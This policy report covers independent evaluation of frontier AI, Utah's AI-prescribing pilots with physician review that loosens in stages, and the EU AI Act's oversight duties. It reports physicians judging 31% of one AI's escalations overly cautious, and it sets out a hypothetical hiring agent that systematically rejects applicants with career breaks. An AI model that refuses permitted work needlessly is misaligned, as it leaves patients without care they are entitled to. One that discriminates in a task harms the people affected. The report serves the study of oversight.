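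Evaluators can also leak secrets by accident. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and tried to reach its internal data in May. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. Developers have good reason to ask how an evaluator stores its files. Letting evaluators work on company equipment reduces the risk of a leak, but it also makes it easier for the company to see what the evaluators are looking at.

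Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, replies more broadly that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on judgements whose basis is hidden. Scientists have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and developers do not make standard claims that an auditor could mark true or false. If only METR and Anthropic can see the evidence, other researchers cannot find mistakes in the method or improve it.

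Her argument is stronger for disclosing methods than for disclosing every underlying number. Anthropic could, for example, let METR publish how it separated the effect of AI from the effect of extra computing power, with rounded or delayed figures. It could also let a second evaluator read the redacted evidence and publish its own estimate. If the second evaluator estimated 1.3 and METR estimated 2, readers would learn that the evidence was ambiguous without seeing any of it.

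The evidence could also be given to public officials. Mowshowitz supports Kelsey Piper's proposal that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic for what it knows. A subpoena would bypass the company's power to redact, but legislators would need technical staff to interpret the material and would have to keep it secure.

### Access by invitation or by law

Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily. It has also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The FRONTIER Act, a US bill, proposes independent verification. Whether a legal requirement improves on voluntary access depends on who chooses the evaluator and who decides what is redacted. If the developer kept both powers, a law could make reviews more common without making them more independent.

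A law could help most with the threshold problem by requiring developers to hand over their records at fixed times, whether or not they believed they had crossed the threshold. An evaluator who reached an unwelcome conclusion would not need the company's goodwill to return the following year. The law would also require reluctant developers to take part, whereas under voluntary access the companies with the most to hide can decline.

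However, Cotra's doubts about measurement also apply to verification by law. She worries that talk of "auditing" and "verifying" is premature while the science is young. If a law required evaluators to certify models as safe, they might end up checking only whether the developer had filled in the right documents. METR's estimate for Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, so a legal limit of two would invite disputes about method. Legislators could avoid this by first requiring that evaluators get access to records and publish their reasons, then adding pass marks once evaluators can measure the risk more reliably.

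## AI prescribing in Utah under oversight that loosens in stages

Companies that want AI to prescribe medicine in Utah need the state government's permission and must report to it every month in return. This gives the state more power over them than METR has over Anthropic, whose unreleased models METR can examine only while Anthropic allows it. Utah grants permission through a "regulatory mitigation agreement", which sets aside a particular state rule for one company and one product for up to 12 months. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the main purpose is to gather evidence on whether the rule should change. The office can sign an agreement only if the agency that regulates the field also agrees, which for medicine is the Division of Professional Licensing.

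### Doctronic's renewals

Doctronic, a New York startup, signed the first medical agreement in October 2025. Its service went live in December, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026). The signed agreement, still titled *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026), lets the software renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but not start a new drug or change a treatment plan. The roughly 190 eligible drugs include blood pressure tablets, antidepressants and contraceptives, but no controlled substances.

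A patient first proves her identity and sends a photograph of her prescription label or bottle. The software checks a prescription database for a more recent dose, then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and changes in her health. It either sends the renewal to her pharmacy or passes the case to a doctor. She can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to a doctor.

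The original rules required physicians to check renewals for the first 250 patients before they reached the pharmacy, renewals for the next 1,000 patients after they reached it, and then 5–10% of renewals each month. The office later required 250 prescriptions in each group of drugs before that group could advance. This was a clear improvement, since 250 cases spread over 190 drugs average little more than one per drug. Moving to the second phase also requires the office's approval. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* says physicians check only 10% of cases in that phase, which would mean the full review of the next 1,000 patients had been dropped.

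### Nolla's acne prescriptions

Nolla Health's acne pilot, which began on 5 October 2026, goes further because the AI starts a treatment instead of continuing one that a doctor chose. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reported three stages of physician review. The table compares these stages with the terms for Doctronic and Legion Health. Legion Health's terms come from TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*.

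| Company | What its AI may do | Physician approves first | Physician reviews afterwards | Later checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renew about 190 drugs | 250 prescriptions in each drug group | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |
| Legion Health | Renew some psychiatric drugs | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Samples, and audits after incidents |
| Nolla Health | Start topical acne treatments | First 100 patients | Patients 101 to 500 | A weekly sample |

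The office's general description of such pilots differs in some details. Two independent physicians approve every prescription in the first stage. To advance, the company needs at least 95% agreement between physicians and the AI, and no missed "hard stops", the rules that make the software refuse patients or refer them to a doctor. In the last stage, physicians audit at least 10% of prescriptions each month.

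The limit on what the AI may prescribe applies to every patient at every stage, and only the physician's review loosens over time. Nolla's system can choose topical treatments such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid, but not oral medicines such as isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause birth defects. This limits the harm a bad decision can do. The physician's job is to catch a bad choice from the permitted list, such as an acne cream for a rash that is not acne.

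The hard stops include being under 18, severe acne, pregnancy and breastfeeding. They are weaker than the drug list because the software relies on the patient to say she is pregnant, whereas it cannot order isotretinoin whatever she tells it. The office, like Dayos with its help desk tickets, is less willing to let AI act alone where harm would be hard to undo.

### Who can stop a pilot, and who is liable

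Doctronic's monthly reports to the office cover how many renewals the AI accepted and refused, how often physicians agreed with it, what complaints were made, and any harm the company learns of. Pilots of Nolla's type require monthly safety summaries and quarterly reports. The office audits the companies while their agreements run, and outside auditors examine decision logs that omit patients' names. Doctronic must also tell users how to complain directly to the office, so that the state does not rely entirely on the company to report problems.

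In the acne pilot, a critical system failure, a data breach or a severe adverse event sends every prescription back to physicians for approval. The company must report the event within 24 hours, but it may not find out about a bad skin reaction if the patient stops using the cream or sees another doctor.

The office can end an agreement at any time and for any reason, but the state's Medical Licensing Board does not have that power. In an April 2026 letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended suspending Doctronic's pilot immediately and complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. The state refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that physicians were still approving every renewal and that the Board's role was advisory. They offered to share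 data on the pilot and later set up a joint working group with the Board.

It was reasonable for the office to refuse to stop the pilot while a doctor approved each renewal, but that reason won't apply in the next phase, when doctors will no longer do so. The Board will still have no power to stop the pilot, although it has more clinical expertise than the office that does.

Anyone harmed by a prescription can sue the company. Utah's contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), bars the company from using its terms of service to escape liability for harm from the AI's output. Participating companies must also carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or set aside their own money for claims.

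The physician's position is less clear. Every prescription carries a licensed physician's name, and the office says licensing standards are "untouched". Yet in the Doctronic agreement, the Division promises not to discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber of a renewal that relied on the AI, provided the physician has no direct contact with the patient. This is fair to a physician who never saw the case and makes her less likely to become what Elish calls a liability sponge, but it also weakens the assurance that a doctor's name gives a patient.

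### Doctronic's first results

About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that neither the company nor the public had notified the office of a serious safety incident. Outside testers had found weaknesses that a hostile user might exploit. The office did not yet have robust evidence that the pilot benefited patients.

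Fierce Healthcare reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate for 97% of the recommendations. At these rates, the AI would recommend 720 renewals out of 1,000 requests. The first physician would agree with about 655 of them, and about 22 would have neither physician's approval.

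The 97% figure is biased in the AI's favor because the second physician reviewed only cases that the first had questioned. A second physician would probably have objected to some of the 655 accepted renewals too. The sample was also small, and the physicians worked for Doctronic, though the office has started an independent review.

Neither figure would meet Legion's target of more than 98%. But the State of Utah reported in slides for the Board that physicians agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other. If two careful doctors disagree on 9% of renewals, even a perfect system could not reach 98% agreement with one of them. A regulatory agreement therefore needs to define which disagreements count, preferably by how much harm the AI's choice could have caused.

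Physicians also considered 31% of the AI's escalations for clinical reasons "overly cautious". Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's chief executives, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That would help some patients, but the tuned system would differ from the one the physicians checked.

### What 100 or 500 cases can show

Staged review is a form of validated deployment, and the strength of the evidence from each stage depends on how many cases physicians review. If the true rate of serious errors were *p*, the chance of finding none in the first *n* cases would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so 3/*n* is the approximate 95% upper bound on the error rate if physicians find no serious errors. The bound is 3% after 100 cases without a serious error and 0.6% after 500. For one of Doctronic's drug groups, 250 such cases give a bound of 1.2%.

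After Nolla's first stage, the AI could still make a serious error with three patients in every 100. The true rate may be much lower, but 100 cases are too few to show that.

Even these bounds assume that early patients resemble later ones, that errors occur independently and that the system does not change. Early users may be younger and have milder acne than later ones. The calculation also assumes that reviewers catch every serious error. If they catch only half, the bounds double to 6% and 1.2%. Physicians who work from the AI's notes may miss a problem the AI never asked about, and a second physician with the same notes would probably miss it too.

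The conditions for advancing also don't require a clean record, since a 95% agreement rate allows five disagreements in 100 cases. If one of those five involved a serious error, the upper bound on the serious error rate would rise from 3% to about 4.7%.

The rule against missed hard stops is stricter, but only patients who should trigger a hard stop can test it. If 20 of the first 500 patients were pregnant or had another reason for exclusion, and the software caught all 20, its true miss rate for such patients could still be up to about 14%. Testers could pose as excluded patients, which would provide far more cases without putting anyone at risk.

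Rare harms are harder to find. If a treatment seriously harms one patient in 5,000, there is a 90% chance that none of the first 500 will be affected. Among 50,000 patients, about 10 would be. Ruling out a rate above one in 5,000 would take about 15,000 cases without serious harm, so the state has to rely on the drug list, complaints and reports of harm long after the intensive review ends.

### Restarting review after a model change

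A clean record applies only to the version of the system that produced it. If Nolla replaced its model after patient 500, the new model could make mistakes the old one never made, and physicians would already be checking only a sample. The office's list of events that restart full review does not include a model change. All parties must sign changes to Nolla's written protocol, but a company could update a model without changing the protocol. Doctronic's plan even includes feeding clinical outcomes back into the AI's training.

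The simplest rule would reset *n* to zero after any change that could affect prescribing, including a new model, new instructions or a lower threshold for approval. Companies would object that this penalizes them for improving their systems, since a system updated monthly might never leave the first stage.

Physicians would have fewer cases to review if the new version were run on the 500 old cases and they read only those it decided differently from the old version. If it changed 15 decisions, they would read 15 cases instead of 500. But old records cannot show whether the new version asks patients the right questions, so physicians should also approve its first 100 live prescriptions. That would repeat Nolla's first stage but not the next 400 reviews.

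### Doctors' objections and the case for access

The Board's main clinical argument is that a renewal is a medical decision, because someone has to check that the drug still works and the dose is still right. For lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, a pharmacist can measure the patient's blood pressure, but Doctronic's AI cannot (Drug Topics, 2026). The American College of Physicians (ACP) also objects to renewals that no physician reviews at the time, and argues that agreement rates alone do not show that the system is safe to use independently.

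The arithmetic supports the ACP on this point. Agreement between the physician and the AI also cannot reveal a problem that neither could see. The state has responded to part of the criticism by removing two drugs and tightening its health record requirements.

The case for the pilots is that many patients cannot easily see a doctor. According to Doctronic's proposal, all but five of Utah's counties have too few primary care physicians in at least some areas. A renewal costs $4, according to *The Chatbot Will See You Now* by the law firm Dinsmore, compared with $39 for a video visit with one of Doctronic's doctors. Nolla's service starts at $4.99 a month. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-chief executive, told Fierce Healthcare that missed medication causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty getting a prescription.

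How good the AI has to be depends on what would happen without it. Doctronic argues that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient, in which case the AI's questions are an extra check. But some patients would otherwise have had their blood pressure taken, and they lose that check when the AI handles the renewal. The agreement limits this loss by requiring a visit after a certain number of renewals. Longer prescriptions might remove much of the inconvenience of renewals without any AI, so the state should compare the pilot with that option as well as with current practice.

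Utah is expanding the programme before it has settled these questions. Vaidya's *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (2026) reported three new pilots in October that could eventually operate without human review. On 24 November the office posted a draft law for the 2027 legislative session. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), the draft defines "meaningful review" as a licensed provider's evaluation of "the specific output for the specific individual" before that output reaches the patient. Under that definition, only Nolla's first 100 patients would receive meaningful review.

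## Legal duties on logs and human oversight in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets general duties for every company that sells or uses certain AI systems in the EU, whereas Utah negotiates separate terms with each company that wants its AI to prescribe. Authorities can fine companies that ignore the Act's duties, unlike Singapore's guidance, which is voluntary. A "provider" under the Act is a company that develops a system and markets it under its own name. The Act's main duties on logs and human oversight cover only high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed them until at least December 2027.

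### Why most agents are not high-risk

A system can be high-risk for two reasons. It may be a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside assessment under EU safety law, as many medical devices do. Or its provider may intend it for a use listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas, including education, employment and justice. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives CV-sorting software as an example of such a use. A provider may argue that a system with an Annex III use poses no significant risk, but it must document its reasons and register the system. It cannot make this argument for a system that profiles people, such as an agent that ranks job applicants.

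The original Act does not mention agents. The 2026 amendments include "Agentic AI" in a list of technology codes for assessment bodies but do not define it. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) therefore classifies agents by what they do and whom they affect. Under this classification, a recruitment agent is high-risk, while a coding agent or a customer service agent that pays refunds normally has only transparency duties, such as telling people that they are dealing with AI. The customer service agent would become high-risk if it also helped decide who gets credit.

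The retailer's refund agent is therefore outside the high-risk class, even though it could lose $115,200 in a weekend, because the class exists to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, not a retailer's money. Dayos's help desk agent would probably be outside it too, but an AI prescriber like Nolla's would probably be included because EU law generally treats software that makes treatment decisions as a medical device. In its FAQ, the Commission cites an estimate, made while it was preparing the Act, that the law would impose no duties for 85% of AI systems.

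Borderline cases depend on guidelines that the Commission was supposed to publish by 2 February 2026. According to Arendt's *AI Act*, it was still consulting on drafts in July.

### Which duties apply now

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the timetable in July 2026. The table gives the dates from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

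| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses of AI, and a duty to support staff's understanding of AI | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026 |
| New bans on AI that generates sexual deepfakes or child abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk duties for Annex III uses, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026 |
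| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028, postponed from 2 August 2027 |

For a recruitment agent, the duties on risk management, logging, information and human oversight therefore start in December 2027. Article 73, on reporting serious incidents, is in a different chapter that the amending law did not postpone, but it probably does not yet bind any provider of a recruitment agent. The Act applies to high-risk systems that were on the market before December 2027 only if their design changes significantly after that date, and the Commission's timeline does not list incident reporting among the rules that authorities now enforce. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk already have a similar reporting duty under Article 55, as Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* explains.

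The exemption for older systems also covers the companies that use them. If a provider released a recruitment agent in November 2027, neither the provider nor its customers would have to meet the high-risk duties until the agent's design changed significantly. Public authorities must comply by August 2030 at the latest. The exemption suits software that stays the same for years better than agents whose underlying model changes every few months, though a provider could argue that a new model is not a significant change in design.

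The EU postponed the duties partly because technical standards were missing. A provider that follows an official harmonised standard can presume it complies with the matching part of the Act. Without one, it must decide for itself how detailed a log should be. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management.

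Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has only postponed the problem. The amending law supports her second point, since it leaves the articles on risk management, logging, information, human oversight and deployers' duties unchanged. It did weaken the duty on AI literacy. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI sufficiently, but now they must take measures to support that understanding, without guaranteeing any particular level. Until December 2027, an employer can therefore put a recruiter in charge of an agent after a short course and never check what the recruiter learned. However, EU data protection law already restricts fully automated decisions about people.

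### Six duties and one recruitment agent

The table lists the duties that turn controls into oversight.

| Article | Who must act | What they must do | What results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Provider | Find, reduce and test for foreseeable risks throughout the system's life | A record of known risks and of the residual risk the provider accepts |
| 12, logging | Provider | Build in automatic logging | A log that others can use to trace problems |
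| 13, information | Provider | Explain what the system can do, where it fails and how to oversee it | Instructions for use |
| 14, human oversight | Provider | Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it | The means to override and stop |
| 26, use | Deployer | Assign capable overseers, monitor the system, keep logs and suspend use if there is a risk | Overseers with authority, and at least six months of logs |
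| 73, serious incidents | Provider | Report to the national authority | A report that the authority must act on |

In a hypothetical case set in 2028, a logistics company uses an agent to fill 150 jobs that attract 2,000 applicants. The agent reads CVs, ranks applicants, books interviews and emails rejections. It wrongly treats any career break of more than a year as a lack of experience. It rejects 180 of the 200 applicants who took such a break (90%) and 1,080 of the other 1,800 (60%). Many of the breaks were for childcare, so the fault mostly harms women.

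Under Article 9, the provider should have checked whether the agent treated career breaks unfairly before selling it, since they are a well-known source of unfairness in hiring. It could give the agent 500 pairs of CVs that differ only in a two-year break and count how often the result changes. The provider of a recruitment agent assesses its own compliance, because only some biometric systems among the Annex III uses currently need an outside assessment.

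Article 12, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, requires logging that helps people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system after its sale and during use. A good log for this agent would link each rejection to the CV, the criteria, the tools the agent called and the model version. An analyst could then sort the 1,260 rejections by career break and find the gap between 90% and 60% in an afternoon. But Article 12 does not require anyone to make this comparison. If the log goes to a recruiter who has never compared rejection rates, the provider has still met its logging duty and the fault remains.

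The provider can close that gap by stating in the Article 13 instructions what the employer should look for. An instruction to compare rejection rates each week for applicants with and without career breaks would be much better than a warning that unusual CVs may affect results, which the employer could hardly use. The instruction would also have legal force, because deployers must follow the instructions and monitor the system on that basis.

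The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to enable overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand the system's limits, detect anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, override or ignore it, and halt the system in a safe state. The article does not require a person to approve every decision. Only remote biometric identification needs confirmation by two people, with some exceptions.

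The employer could still require a recruiter to approve every rejection. Reviewing all 1,260 at 30 seconds each would take her ten and a half hours. Each rejection gives the reason "insufficient recent experience", which is believable for any single applicant, and the pattern is visible only in the totals. Her review would help more if the employer had trained her on pairs of similar CVs to question that reason when she saw a career break.

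If she does notice the pattern, she can press the stop button only if the company lets her. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". If only the head of recruitment may pause the agent, and he is on holiday, the agent keeps sending rejections while she looks for someone who can reach him. The provider met its duty under Article 14 by building a working stop function, but the employer has broken Article 26 because it assigned oversight to someone without the authority to carry it out.

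If the employer has reason to think that using the agent as instructed presents a risk, Article 26 also requires it to suspend the agent and to inform the provider and the national authority without undue delay. The employer must tell applicants that it uses the agent. Before using the agent on current employees who want a promotion, it must also tell them and their representatives.

The six-month minimum for keeping logs may be too short. A mother rejected for a job who learns in the eighth month that several other mothers were also rejected may find that the employer has deleted the evidence. The article also requires the period to suit the system's purpose. In recruitment, employers should therefore keep logs at least until applicants can no longer sue, as far as data protection law allows.

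If the employer identifies a serious incident, which can include a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, it must immediately tell the provider, and then the authority. According to Blue Note Logic's *Reporting of serious incidents*, the provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between the AI system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. In some cases the limit is two days. The European Commission's *Article 73* gives the authority seven days from the report to take appropriate measures.

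Reporting matters most for the provider's other customers. If 200 employers use the same agent and each has only a few applicants with career breaks, they may all miss a problem. The authority can compare reports, which is why the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the duty as an early warning system. Bodies that enforce equality law can also ask the authority for documents about the agent, which the authority must obtain from the provider or the employer if necessary.

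### Why agents strain these rules

*Regulating AI Agents* argues that the Act assumes a system with clear boundaries, fairly stable risks and a clear division of roles. Agents often lack all three, and an assessment made in one setting may be of little use in another. In one of the article's examples, Claude ran a small vending business. An improved version did much better than the original in Anthropic's offices, but at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal* it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console.

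Both overseers and authorities can be too slow to intervene. The recruitment agent could process all 2,000 applications overnight, before the recruiter arrives, unless the software makes it wait for her. Authorities are slower still, with 15 days allowed for a report and seven more for a response. According to the article, dividing enforcement between national authorities and the EU's AI Office may also delay action. Under the 2026 amendments, the AI Office supervises most agents whose provider also developed the underlying model. If a national authority asks it to look into one of these agents, the Office has up to four months to say whether it will. Only the employer, which has a duty to suspend the agent, can therefore respond fast enough.

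Stopping the agent does not undo what it has already done. Article 14 gives the recruiter a way to reverse the agent's output, but once the emails have gone out and other people have taken the 150 jobs, she can do little more than apologize. Holding every rejection for three days would give her time to correct mistakes, but applicants would wait longer for an answer.

Responsibility becomes harder to trace when several agents share the work. An employer might use one agent to extract facts from CVs, another to rank applicants and a third to book interviews, each from a different supplier. If the extracting agent does not recognise Portuguese degree titles and records "no degree", the ranking agent will correctly apply the employer's criteria to false information. Its log will accurately record how it ranked the applicant, but a recruiter reading it will see an applicant without a degree.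 *Regulating AI Agents* calls this a many-hands problem and doubts that disclosure duties can solve it.

The amended Article 25 partly addresses this problem by requiring the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its suppliers on the information and technical access it needs. Authorities can now fine companies that do not comply. But suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose model. If the extracting agent were an exempt tool, no one would be legally required to explain to the provider how the agent reads degree titles.

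After the assessment, an employer might connect the recruitment agent to a web search so that it can look up applicants. The agent could then come across someone's religion or illness, a possibility the provider never considered in its tests. In its FAQ, the Commission advises providers to anticipate changes in their risk management and notes that a substantial modification can require a new assessment. Under Article 25, whoever makes such a modification takes on the provider's duties. An employer could therefore become a provider by connecting one tool, perhaps without realising it. The same can happen if it uses a general office agent to rank applicants. The original provider must then help with documents and access, unless it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses, as many sellers of general agents probably will.

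Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. They advise providers to start by listing all of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. This list makes new tools easier to notice, and software that blocks unlisted tools would be safer still.

As of early 2026 the AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents. Nannini and colleagues also cite a report in which the Future Society, a policy organisation, concluded that the standards then in preparation would probably not fully cover the risks. *Regulating AI Agents* has three authors, two of whom work at the Future Society, so its criticism and the report's are not independent.

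### Review during, throughout and after the work

No single form of review deals with all these difficulties, but an employer can review selected actions before they take effect, monitor continuously, and review actions afterwards.

The recruiter could spend her ten and a half hours reviewing only the 126 rejections closest to the cut-off, at five minutes each. This would help applicants the recruitment agent had wrongly rejected by a small margin, but it would do little for those with career breaks if the agent ranked them far below the cut-off.

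Continuous monitoring would help applicants who have taken a long break. Software could compare rejection rates as the agent works and pause it when a gap is unlikely to be chance. About 20 of the first 200 applicants would have taken a long break, and the agent would have rejected about 18 of them. If it rejected them at the same 60% rate as everyone else, the chance of 18 or more rejections out of 20 would be about 0.4%. The software could stop the agent after roughly 18 such rejections instead of 180. If the employer held rejection emails for three days, those 18 people would never receive one. The employer would need a strict threshold, because software that compares dozens of groups every day will sometimes find a gap by chance.

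The employer also needs to know which group each applicant belongs to. A CV shows career breaks, but it usually does not show ethnicity or disability, and EU law normally restricts the use of data about them. The 2026 amendments allow deployers of high-risk systems to use this data in exceptional cases, when it is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and strict safeguards are in place. The amendments do not require anyone to look for bias this way.

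The monitor would still miss faults that affect no particular group. To find these, a second recruiter could judge 60 rejected applications each month without seeing the agent's reasons, then compare her decisions with the log. If a CV shows a degree from Lisbon and the log shows none, she has found the extraction error, which could not be detected from the ranking agent's record alone. This review comes too late for some applicants, but the employer can reopen their cases and the provider can correct the agent.

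The Act does not prescribe this combination, although Article 14 requires oversight in proportion to the system's risk and autonomy, and Article 26 requires monitoring. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that authorities also need more than occasional checks to oversee agents and intervene in time. An authority could, for example, ask employers for monthly rejection rates, but it would need staff who can interpret them. According to the article, governments probably cannot currently afford that expertise.

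### Whether the reviewer takes the blame

Critics of human oversight could object that Article 26 gives the employer a scapegoat. The recruiter, whose name is on 1,260 approvals, may become what Elish calls a liability sponge. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* notes that if a system causes harm, how closely the overseer followed the instructions will matter.

However, Articles 14 and 26 impose their duties on companies. The provider must supply a system that the recruiter can understand and stop, and the employer must ensure she has the competence, training, authority and support to do so. A log showing that she spent 30 seconds on each approval is evidence against an employer that gave her no time to read. An authority investigating who was responsible should therefore examine her workload and powers before her decisions.

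This answers the objection as far as the Act's own penalties are concerned, but neither article prevents the employer from dismissing her. Article 26 also leaves the employer free to organise oversight as it likes, including how many rejections she reviews in a day. And Green doubts that people can reliably do what oversight policies require, however well their employer trains them.

The Commission could reduce both problems in the guidelines it has to write on Articles 14 and 26. It could specify that "necessary support" includes enough time for each case, and that employers must test their reviewers with planted errors before relying on them.
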